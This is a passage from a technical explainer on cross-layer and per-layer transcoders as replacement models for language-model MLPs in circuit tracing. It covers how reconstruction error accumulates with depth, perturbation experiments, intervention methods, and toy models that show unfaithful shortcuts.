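| Outputs aligned, errors at right angles | 17 | 1.4 | 8% |

The outputs would align if, for instance, many layers amplified the same signal. The error at each layer is the same in every row, yet the combined error ranges from negligible to larger than the signal. So the 50% can't be calculated from the 11.5%, even if we ignore that layers can amplify or shrink the errors they inherit. The two numbers also describe different tokens, since the reconstruction error isn't restricted to tokens that pass the filter.

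We also can't tell from the two numbers how much of the damage came from inherited error, because the fresh errors alone might have changed many of the answers. Evaluating the same CLT on clean inputs would help to separate the two kinds of error, but Ameisen and colleagues report only the error-propagating result.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku

The team also trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable commercial model from Anthropic. For this model, they used a higher sparsity penalty for larger CLTs because L0 would otherwise have increased with size. The largest CLT had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens.

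| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Top-token agreement when fully replaced | 50% | none stated |

The Haiku CLT had almost twice the error, even with more than twice as many active features. *Circuit Tracing* gives no agreement rate for Haiku, and the higher error doesn't necessarily mean the rate would be lower. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models amplified inherited quantisation error less than smaller ones, which would help a replaced Haiku. On the other hand, the 80% filter would probably select harder tokens for Haiku than for the 18-layer model.

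The missing number matters because the team's most ambitious explanations are about Haiku, including how it plans rhymes before writing a line of poetry and how it gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for a state capital. These explanations rely on local replacement models, supported by experiments on Haiku itself, and not on a fully replaced Haiku.

### A hard test and two softer ones

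Ameisen and colleagues call full replacement a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere in the computation can severely degrade the result. In the Dallas example, if the transcoders fail to activate a feature for Texas, later features may lack the information needed to produce "Austin", in which case the answer is wrong even if the transcoders reproduced everything else well.

They also used two measures that give partial credit. Both come from attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how one prompt leads to one prediction in the local replacement model. The nodes are the input tokens, active features, transcoder errors and possible output tokens, and the edges show how strongly one node affects another. An error node has no inputs, so any path traced back to it ends there without an explanation.

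The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens instead of error nodes.

The replacement score is stricter because losses multiply along a path. If errors account for a fifth of the influence at every step, 64% is left after two steps and 51% after three. On a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", with the target "telephone", the largest CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The largest set of PLTs had 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differed much more than the completeness scores, probably in part because PLT graphs tend to have longer paths.

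Neither score measures accumulated error, because errors don't accumulate in the local model. A prompt can have a good replacement score even if the fully replaced model gets it wrong.

The team used the local model for most of the work because they wanted to explain the original model, and the fully replaced model gave a different answer on half of the test prompts. Explaining how it reached that answer would not have explained the original's. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function exactly at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point. The local model's exact match on a prompt doesn't guarantee that it would react to a disturbance as the original does, and the team tested that separately.

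Shabalin and Piotrowski still see full replacement as the standard to aim for. They argue that a replacement model should explain the original's behaviour completely on its own, which a model that depends on recorded errors cannot do.

### Replications on open models

Several groups have since trained transcoders on openly available models, but they have mostly evaluated them in other ways. The closest replication is *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, which trained a CLT with 589,824 features on the 12-layer GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text. The CLT had an L0 of 79 and a "token accuracy" of 59%, which Goodfire describes as consistent with the Anthropic results.

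Goodfire doesn't define token accuracy or describe the tokens it tested, so it is unclear what the extra nine points mean. If it applied the same filter, 59% would be a slightly better result in a shallower model, where errors pass through fewer layers. If it counted every token, the two percentages measure different things. Like the Anthropic team, Goodfire switched to the local replacement model for its case study, which examines how GPT-2 completes a sentence about a war that began in 1711.

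*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a larger collaboration between researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, compared many CLT and PLT designs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers ranked the designs by replacement score, which they measured on 260 prompts for GPT-2. CLTs generally did better than PLTs, though not dramatically, even with roughly equal numbers of parameters. This replicates the ranking from the 18-layer model, but on one of the less strict measures.

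In one experiment they did measure a fully replaced GPT-2, using per-layer transcoders that each had an additional linear connection from input to output. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.33. They then trained the transcoders further, partly to reduce this divergence, and it fell to 0.20. The average reconstruction error barely changed, and the replacement score got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705.

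The fully replaced model had moved closer to the original, but the graphs had become less complete. A replacement score therefore can't substitute for a missing agreement rate. Shabalin and Piotrowski class the score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name.

This limits what can be learned from *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs and tests it on the same two models. The paper reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, and concludes that the library reproduces the behaviour of earlier, closed implementations. But its CLTs explained only 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. If the two papers normalise the error in the same way, that leaves two to three times as much variance unexplained as in the 18-layer model. *CLT-Forge* gives no agreement rate to show how much this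 matters when every MLP is replaced.

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) replaces every MLP with transcoders in a 410-million-parameter language model that identifies cell types. On held-out data from a heart cell atlas, the replaced model had a somewhat higher loss than the original, but a much lower one than a version with the MLPs removed. The version without MLPs is a useful baseline for judging how much of the MLPs' contribution the transcoders preserve. The 18-layer model's 50% top-token match lacks this baseline because the Anthropic team compared their transcoders with thresholded neurons, not with removed MLPs.

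Comparable agreement rates are lacking even though transcoders are available for many models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a software library for drawing attribution graphs, supports published CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, as well as PLTs for Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models of many sizes. Training new transcoders for a small model is also feasible. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100 GPU, though one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take over 3,800 hours.

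## Disturbing the 18-layer model and measuring the gap layer by layer

Top-token agreement is measured only at the end of the model, so it can't show where the errors grew. In a second experiment on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues followed a disturbance from one layer to the next. This is their most direct evidence on error growth with depth, although it uses the local replacement model rather than the fully replaced one.

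### The design

On its own prompt, the local replacement model matches the original exactly. If someone pushes both models in the same way and they end up in different states, the difference must come from how they respond to the push. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both models on the prompt and record their activations at every layer.
2. Push both models in the same way at one token position, and run them again.
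3. For each model, subtract the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones. This gives the net change.
4. Compare the two net changes at each layer after the push.

The team froze the attention patterns in both models, so changes in attention can't cause any disagreement between them. Transcoder features can still switch on or off in response to the disturbance.

The recorded errors play no part in the comparison. In the earlier notation, let $d$ be the change in the original MLP's input and $\hat{d}$ the change in the transcoder's input. The MLP's output changes by $M(x+d) - M(x)$. The transcoder's output, with the recorded error $e$ added back, changes by

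$$[T(x+\hat{d}) + e] - [T(x) + e] = T(x+\hat{d}) - T(x)$$

The error cancels, so the experiment compares only the responses.

The team used two measures. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the net changes and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Normalised squared error also counts differences in length. If the normalisation is by the squared length of the original's net change, the two measures are related by

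$$\text{error} = 1 + s^2 - 2sc$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity and $s$ is the length of the replacement's net change divided by the length of the original's. A model that didn't respond at all would have $s = 0$ and an error of 1.

| Cosine similarity | Relative length | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.0 |

### Three kinds of push

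The first kind of perturbation adds a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. The feature's activation depends on this direction, so the replacement model is especially sensitive to it, while the original may not be. The second kind adds a random direction, which may lie mostly in dimensions the model hardly uses.

The third kind of disturbance changes a feature in an earlier layer and lets the effect travel forward. Ameisen and colleagues think this produces the most realistic disturbances. That seems right, because the transcoder approximates real MLP outputs by combining its features' output vectors, so changing a feature resembles something the model might do by itself.

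### Direction and length

One layer after the push, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees. By the formula above, the lowest error possible at that angle is 0.36, so nearly all of the 0.4 comes from the direction, and the length must be roughly right. (This is approximate, since both numbers are averages.)

The 0.8 is among the better results. For the largest CLT, the cosine similarity one layer later ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on where and how the team perturbed the model.

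The discrepancies then compounded over the following layers. The direction of the net change gradually became less accurate. The errors in its length could be much more severe, and Ameisen and colleagues call this effect "catastrophically detrimental". This comparison adds no new reconstruction error, so differences in how the two models respond to the disturbance are enough to make them diverge.

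Larger dictionaries did worse than smaller ones. Their directions were only slightly less accurate, but their lengths were further off. On undisturbed text, by contrast, larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error and higher top-token agreement.

### Frozen normalisation

The lengths may go wrong because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation factors fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect. If a push doubles the length of the stream without changing its direction, the transcoder's input also doubles, and so do the activations of its active features (if they have no bias term). Their output can make the stream longer still, which gives the next transcoder an even larger input. The original model limits this kind of growth by recalculating its factors after a push.

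This would explain why the length goes wrong before the direction does, because rescaling an input changes its length but not its direction. It doesn't fully explain why larger dictionaries did worse, since the normalisation is frozen for dictionaries of every size. Perhaps larger dictionaries respond less accurately to begin with, and freezing the normalisation amplifies the difference.

### How an accurate copy can respond wrongly

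*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of a transcoder that reproduces an output exactly but responds wrongly to a perturbation. The transcoder is trained to imitate a one-layer network that outputs the absolute value of each input. Most of the training data is random, but one data point keeps recurring, with its first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

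The original network processes this point like any other. But the transcoder is trained to use few features, so it learns a single feature that detects the whole point and produces all three outputs.

Suppose the feature's activation is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2, and that no other feature is active nearby. On the repeated point the activation is 1, and the output is exactly right. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.8, the first output of the original falls by 0.2 and the others don't change. In the transcoder, the activation falls to 0.8, so all three outputs fall by 0.2. The cosine similarity between the two changes is 0.58, the transcoder's change is 1.7 times as long as the original's, and the normalised error is 2.

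Larger dictionaries have room for more of these narrow features, which may be one reason they responded less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues found that features became narrower as CLTs grew. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. However, the idea that narrow features caused the failures in the 18-layer model is a guess.

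As a remedy, Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. Calculating the whole Jacobian would take a lot of compute, so the method compares how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small random changes in their input. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary. The transcoders in the 18-layer experiment were not trained this way.

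### Per-layer transcoders in the same test

The team repeated the experiment with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Directions were about as accurate as with CLTs. PLTs had lower normalised error one layer after the push, but errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest PLTs, which became noticeable after several layers.

Normalised error depends on the strength of the disturbance. To make disturbances comparable, the team applied them through features in layer 5 and scaled each one to change layer 6's activations by a fixed proportion of their size.

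Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit from shorter paths through the replacement model, since their features write directly to later layers. The evidence for a general advantage is weak, because the directions hardly differed and the slight difference in accumulation appeared in the measure that frozen normalisation may distort.

### From the local model to full replacement

The experiment disturbs the model less than full replacement does. In a fully replaced model, every transcoder adds new error, the disturbance reaches every token position instead of starting at one, and attention patterns also change.

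Frozen normalisation has the opposite effect. A fully replaced model recalculates its normalisation factors, which limits the growth of errors in a way the local model can't. If the team's suspicion is right, the worst errors in length are mostly caused by the local model, and the gradual loss of direction is a better guide to what happens under full replacement.

In the quantised Qwen model that Chen and colleagues studied, later blocks cancelled much of the error they inherited. Transcoders could preserve this self-correction only if they responded in roughly the right direction. A cosine of 0.8 is encouraging, but part of it may come from the push itself, which the residual stream carries forward in both models. If so, the transcoders' own responses could agree less well with those of the original MLPs than 0.8 suggests.

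The pushes may also be easier to handle than real inherited errors, because a push through a feature moves the stream in directions that the dictionary represents. Inherited errors begin as what the dictionary did not reproduce, so they may point in directions that its features respond to poorly.

### Why the interventions still worked

These results seem to conflict with the team's many successful interventions, in which they changed features and saw the effects their attribution graphs predicted. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completes "36+59=" with 95. When the team suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if the final digits had been 9 and 9. (Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.)

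Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the apparent conflict and suspect that several factors explain it. One important difference is that they intervened in the original model. They mostly used constrained patching, in which they changed a feature, calculated the effect on the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and held those outputs fixed. The original MLPs then did all the later computation, so transcoder errors could not build up there.

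It also means that researchers check each prediction against the original model's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this keeps the check partly independent of the replacement model, because a replacement with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

The alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the transcoder features at every layer in the range. If the experimenter changes a feature in layer 1, the features in layer 2 change in response, then those in layer 3, and so on to the end of the range, where the final state goes back into the original model. This captures knock-on effects that constrained patching leaves out. But each step encodes and decodes an already altered stream, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that iterative patching often leads to cascading errors. The local replacement model in the disturbance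 experiment also recalculates its features at each layer, but through the whole model.

The interventions were also a more forgiving test. The team usually changed a whole group of features, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and used the layers that gave the largest effect. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, so only the effects further along the chain really test the graph.

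The team also chose how strongly to intervene. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and one of its features promotes an A in second place. Setting that feature to −1 times its normal activation had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times had a visible effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that some interventions in the team's companion paper on Haiku multiplied features by up to 15, which may put a model into states it would never reach naturally.

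A more systematic test gave a result between the two extremes. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so they were a fairly good guide to which effects would be larger. A rank correlation doesn't show whether the estimated sizes were right, and this one didn't take the sign of the effects into account. Across all their tests, the team could predict effects reasonably well a few layers after a disturbance and much less well many layers after it.

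An intervention can also have the expected effect without confirming the proposed mechanism. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated one of the companion paper's rhyme-planning experiments with open models and open CLTs. It reproduced the overall pattern of the original result, but its probes didn't detect the features for planned words that should appear at the line break according to the original explanation.

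## Why cross-layer transcoders accumulate less error than stacked per-layer ones

Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs matched the 18-layer model's top token more often than PLTs did, and that errors from a disturbance grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs. The usual explanation is that information in a CLT passes through fewer features on its way to the output, so less of it is lost. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) makes a related case for CLTs on a protein language model, contrasting them with "isolated layerwise approximations".

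This explanation holds only if features that write directly to later layers reduce the number of steps, and if the original model repeats computations often enough for the reduction to matter. The CLT's advantage must also come from more than its size, because a CLT has many more parameters than a set of PLTs with the same number of features.

A replacement can end up with less error by adding less new error at each layer or by handling error from earlier layers better. Only the second counts as slower accumulation, but top-token agreement improves in both cases.

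### Fewer features in a row

Suppose a signal passes through three per-layer features, each of which reads what the previous one wrote and preserves 95% of it. About 86% of the signal ($0.95^3$) is left at the end. If one cross-layer feature instead reads the signal at the start and writes directly to the last layer, 95% is left.

The difference is smaller when layers amplify a signal instead of passing it on, because the residual stream keeps the original copy. Suppose each of three MLPs doubles a signal, taking it from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8. If each per-layer feature adds only 95% of the correct amount, it multiplies the signal by 1.95 instead of 2. After three layers the signal is 7.41, or 93% of the correct value. A cross-layer feature reads the initial 1 and adds 95% of 1, 2 and 4, which gives 7.65, or 96%. After ten layers, the per-layer signal would be at 78% of the correct value and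 the cross-layer signal at 95%.

The equation for the gap between the two streams gives a more general version of this argument. In a fully replaced model, a CLT's response to inherited error at layer $\ell$ is

$$\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\left[a^{\ell'}(\hat{x}^{\ell'}) - a^{\ell'}(x^{\ell'})\right]$$

A PLT has only the term with $\ell' = \ell$, which depends on the stream at layer $\ell$, after all the earlier transcoders have altered it. A CLT also uses features that read the stream at earlier layers, where fewer errors have entered it. The features at the first replaced layer read a stream with no error, so their term is zero at every later layer.

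In the extreme case, every active feature would read from the residual stream at the first layer. Inherited error could not then affect the MLP reconstructions, so they would be the same in error-propagating and clean-input evaluation. A real CLT can't go that far without losing accuracy, because later attention layers bring in information from other tokens that isn't yet in the stream at the first layer.

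### Amplification and the Copenhagen example

Layers seem to repeat information that earlier layers have already written. Heimersheim and Turner found that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in several families of models, and Ameisen and colleagues observed the same in their 18-layer model. Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that this growth lets a layer make room for new information without erasing the old, because normalisation shrinks the old information relative to new information written at a larger scale.

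A signal therefore needs repeated amplification to stay readable. If the stream grows by 5% per layer, an unamplified signal falls to about 44% of its original relative size after 17 layers. Ameisen and colleagues chose CLTs partly to capture the repeated amplification in single features. They describe this repetition as the most extreme case of "cross-layer superposition", in which several MLP layers together carry out a single step.

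One example is the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The attribution graph made with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph, Copenhagen features at layer 1 replace the whole chain. This makes the graph easier to trace, because a single missing feature in the PLT chain would cut off everything before it.

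The team gives average path lengths of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. These numbers come from two graphs of the same prompt, an analogy about capitals, and each is an average over the paths within one graph, weighted by their influence. The team also compared path lengths over a set of ordinary text prompts and reports shorter paths for CLTs, but 2.3 and 3.7 don't summarise that comparison. The team knew that PLTs produced long chains of near-duplicates on the capitals prompt.

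Path length counts the connections, so a path of length 1 goes directly from the token to the output without passing through any feature. On average, the CLT's paths therefore pass through about 1.3 features and the PLTs' through 2.7. If each feature preserved 95% of the signal, about 94% would be left in the CLT and 87% in the PLTs. The real difference might be larger, because the averages exclude paths that end at an error node instead of an input token. Long paths are more likely to reach an error node, so they count for less in the averages.

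### Nine times as many decoders

A decoder block here contains one output vector for every feature at the layer it reads from. A set of PLTs replacing 17 layers has 17 decoder blocks, one for each layer. In a CLT, the features at the first layer need 17 blocks, those at the second layer need 16, and so on, for a total of 153.

| | Encoder blocks | Decoder blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 17 | 17 | 34 |
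| CLT with as many features | 17 | 153 | 170 |

If every layer has the same number of features, the CLT is five times as large, so a CLT with 10 million features is about as large as a set of PLTs with 50 million.

The CLT also gets more use out of each active feature, because L0 counts a feature once no matter how many layers it writes to. Suppose five features are active at each of the 17 layers. Each MLP output in the PLT version combines five vectors, while the CLT can use five at the first layer and 85 at the last, or 45 on average. With more vectors to combine, the CLT should introduce smaller new errors even on clean inputs. Consistent with this, CLTs beat PLTs in the 18-layer model on every measure of reconstruction error and interpretability that the team compared. Part of their lead in top-token agreement must come from this advantage and would exist even if errors built up just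 as quickly in both.

It is fairer to compare them at equal training compute, where CLTs did as well as PLTs or better. A CLT takes more compute per feature, but it needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. Ameisen and colleagues concluded that CLTs are at least as compute-efficient as PLTs and probably more so.

How much this favours CLTs depends on which resources are measured and how. The team measured computation using code that did not exploit sparsity. Code that skipped inactive features would save more computation on CLTs than on PLTs, because a CLT has more decoders. But training a CLT moves more data between processors, and in the team's implementation this increased the network bandwidth needed by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model.

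Ameisen and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that much of the benefit doesn't require separate decoders. Instead of learning an output vector for every later layer, each feature could have a single vector, which linear maps shared by all features would translate from layer to layer. For 17 layers, that would take 136 maps, which together would be tiny compared with the decoders for 10 million features. If such a model did as well as a full CLT, its advantage over per-layer transcoders could hardly be due to having more parameters.

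### When an early feature is wrong

If a cross-layer feature's activation is wrong, its output to every layer is wrong by the same proportion. Suppose a layer 1 feature should write a vector of length 1 to each of 17 layers, all in the same direction, but its activation is 10% too low. The 17 errors of 0.1 point the same way and add up to 1.7. If 17 per-layer features each read the signal separately and wrote one of these vectors, with unrelated errors of 0.1 and random signs, most of the error would cancel, leaving a typical total of $0.1\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.41.

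When later features all read the same original signal, their errors can average out. In the earlier example, repeated reading lost the signal because each feature depended on the output of the one before, so the losses multiplied. Real chains are probably a mixture, since a Copenhagen feature at layer 5 can read both the output of earlier Copenhagen features and what remains of the token's starting vector.

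Missing features are a bigger problem. If error pushes a cross-layer feature below its threshold, its contributions to all later layers vanish. In a set of PLTs, the next layer's Copenhagen feature may still receive enough of the signal from the residual stream to activate. Later CLT features could also make up for the loss in principle, but they were trained on clean inputs, where the early feature already supplied most of the needed output.

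A cross-layer feature also can't react to changes in the residual stream after reading it. In Chen and colleagues' quantised model, later blocks cancelled inherited errors, but an output that a CLT fixed at layer 1 can't do this at layer 10. Such an output can't amplify a later error either, so which kind of transcoder accumulates less error depends on whether the original MLPs would have amplified or reduced the error.

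The first replaced layer receives clean input, so any errors in its features originate there. Other early layers are more vulnerable because they can inherit errors from the layers before them. An inherited error that switches off a layer 3 feature can remove that feature's contribution from 15 layers at once.

### A toy model in which a CLT skips a step

A CLT can also avoid accumulated error by leaving out a step of the original computation. In February 2026, the researcher Georg Lange and coauthors published a small example. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

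$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is either 1 or −1, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1. The network has a residual stream but no attention. Its first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second MLP has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ equals 1, and similarly for $c$ and $d$. The final output $i$ is therefore 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

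A CLT and a set of PLTs, each trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the output of both layers perfectly. The second-layer PLT read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original does. But with enough sparsity pressure, the CLT activated no second-layer features and instead used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of these each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four responded to cases in which one of the pairs was equal.

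In the original network, the answer depends on the intermediate results, so cutting the connection between the two layers makes the answer wrong. A graph of this CLT would instead make it look as if the inputs determine the answer directly, in parallel with the intermediate results.

Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that making a CLT reconstruct every layer, instead of only the final output, would discourage shortcuts, but it didn't help in this example. They also noticed a milder version of the problem in the Copenhagen prompt. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and they then reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement, so if it happens in the original model, the CLT has left it out.

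Lange and coauthors argue that the usual training loss encourages such shortcuts. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined into one long vector. That length grows only with the square root of the number of vectors. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. In a TopK transcoder, the extra vectors add no penalty at all. The loss therefore favours early features that write to many layers.

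### Objections to the toy model

Readers questioned how much the example proves. One asked for inputs on which the CLT's answer is clearly wrong, such as values between −1 and 1, and for a check that the PLTs would do better on them. This reader thought a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange liked the proposed test but thought faithfulness required more than correct predictions. For example, two programs could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly but use different mechanisms, one repeated addition and the other the method taught in school.

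Suppose a lookup feature computes $a-b+c-d$ and has a threshold of 2.5. Among the 16 training inputs, it activates only on $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, where it scores 4. It writes a quarter of its activation to the final output, which gives the correct answer of 1. Now shrink the inputs to $(0.7, -0.7, 0.7, -0.7)$. In the original network, $e$ and $g$ fall to 0.4, their sum is below 1, and the output is 0. The lookup feature still scores 2.8, which is above its threshold, so it outputs 0.7. Lange and coauthors' trained features may have different weights, but this feature fits the training data perfectly and fails on a new input because it skips the second step.

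Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole function, and asked whether it matters that the CLT does so. Lange replied that a one-layer version can't be faithful to a two-step computation, and that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task. This seems right if researchers use the CLT to explain the model, but the shortcut is harmless if they only want a replacement that gives the right answers on familiar inputs.

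A third reader had already tried one of the remedies Lange and coauthors propose, penalising each of a feature's output vectors separately. In CLTs trained on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. This is a single informal report, but it suggests that the square-root discount isn't the only reason CLTs rely on early features.

### Early features in real models

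Lange and coauthors also looked for signs of the same behaviour in the language model GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on it, with 10,000 features per layer and the same training data. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs, which they also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance can't simply reflect how GPT-2's activations vary with depth.

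They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. With PLTs, all the layers contributed about equally to the top prediction, whereas with a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled because it used publicly released transcoders that different groups had trained differently.

The PLT and CLT graphs showed different mechanisms for the same prediction when Gemma 2 2B completed a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". In the PLT graph, part of the prediction came from late features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These features also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT had no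 counterpart to these features. Its graph led almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer, as though the model had memorised the text and used no general grammar.

The paper acknowledges that the CLT might be right about this prompt, since nobody knows the true mechanism. The reader who asked about the one-layer solution also criticised Lange on this point, suggesting that the CLT might just have missed a feature here. Lange replied that the loss encourages CLTs to miss features in middle layers, and that more case studies were under way.

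### Less accumulation without more faithfulness

Features in the first two layers read from a residual stream with little or no inherited error. If the Gemma result is typical, most of what determines a CLT's prediction avoids accumulated error, as in the usual explanation. The toy model shows why this isn't necessarily desirable.

Take the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, for which $e$, $g$ and $i$ should all be 1, and suppose the first layer's reconstruction gives 0.9 for both $e$ and $g$. An accurate per-layer copy of the second MLP adds them, subtracts 1 and outputs 0.8, so a 10% error becomes a 20% error. The CLT does not take $e$ or $g$ as input, so it can still output exactly 1, which makes it better by any measure of accumulated error. But the original second layer would also have output 0.8 if it had received 0.9 and 0.9, so the PLT's larger error matches the original layer's behavior. The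 CLT avoids the error only because it lacks a connection that the original has.

The same difference in causal structure complicates experiments on the original model. In the doubling example, a cross-layer feature writes 1, 2 and 4 to three layers, 7 in total. If an experimenter adds those amounts to the original model's stream during a forward pass, the original MLPs also amplify the earlier additions. The stream gains 1 at the first layer. At the second, the MLP adds 1 and the experimenter adds 2, which brings the total to 4. At the third, the MLP and the experimenter each add 4, which brings it to 12 instead of 7. Ameisen and colleagues warn about this double counting and use constrained patching to avoid it.

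Lange and coauthors also suggest letting each feature write to only a few nearby layers, though they had not yet tested this. It would make long shortcuts harder and training much less compute-intensive. With five decoder blocks per layer, an 80-layer model would have about 400, compared with 3,240 for a full CLT. However, this would also bring back some of the steps that a CLT saves. If each feature could write to five layers, passing a signal through 17 layers would take four features, and if each preserved 95% of the signal, about 81% would be left. Shortcuts within the five layers would also still be possible.

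Lower error accumulation is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness by itself. A better test is whether the replacement responds to a perturbation the way the original model does. In the 18-layer model, CLTs and PLTs matched the direction of the original's response about equally well.

### What released CLTs write to later layers

A CLT can save steps only if its features write substantially through their later decoders. In the 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that some features wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly to every layer through the last, and most fell in between.

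Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of each feature's output goes to later layers in two openly available cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. They squared the lengths of each feature's output vectors and calculated what share of the total went to layers after the one the feature reads from. For most features, the share was above 0.8. Late layers also had a distinct group of features with a share of around 0.5, whose encoder directions closely matched those of single neurons in the original MLP.

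A feature that wrote equally strongly to every available layer would often have a share of about 0.8. Its share would be 25/26, or 0.96, at the first of Gemma's 26 layers and 3/4 at the thirteenth of Llama's 16. So most features write substantially to later layers, though the measure doesn't show how far ahead.

In cross-layer transcoders, the more closely a feature matched a neuron, the less it wrote to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. The same researchers had found that in per-layer transcoders, features resembling neurons accounted for nearly all of the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. They take the two findings together as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original model.

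The negative correlation could also mean that the CLT is working as its designers intended. If several MLPs together amplify a concept, a feature that stands in for all of them need not resemble any one neuron at the layer where it reads. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only two fairly narrow CLTs and leave open whether the features that don't match neurons are faithful.

The directions of a feature's output vectors could help to show whether it amplifies a concept or skips a step. A feature that amplifies a concept should write in much the same direction at every layer, whereas one that skips a step, like those in the toy model, writes an intermediate result at one layer and something different at a later one. The share of squared length doesn't depend on direction, so it would be the same in both cases.

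## A four-layer model with one layer replaced, then all four

Ameisen and colleagues tested their fully replaced 18-layer model only in error-propagating mode. Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested transcoders in all three modes on a much smaller model. We can use their results to check whether replacing every MLP at once degrades the model more than the individual replacements do in total. They also tried training all the transcoders together, which might be expected to stop errors from accumulating.

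### The model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and its loss on held-out text from the Pile is 2.71 nats per token. The transcoders use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active features varies by token and $k$ is the average. Bushnaq and colleagues trained them on 500 million tokens, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features.

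They measured the damage as the increase in cross-entropy. For scale, they also looked up when the original model reached a given loss during training. It reached 2.84 (0.13 above its final loss) after 27% of the training compute, and 3.02 (0.31 above) after only 8%. An increase of a few tenths of a nat therefore returns this model to the loss it had early in training.

### Four times the cost of one

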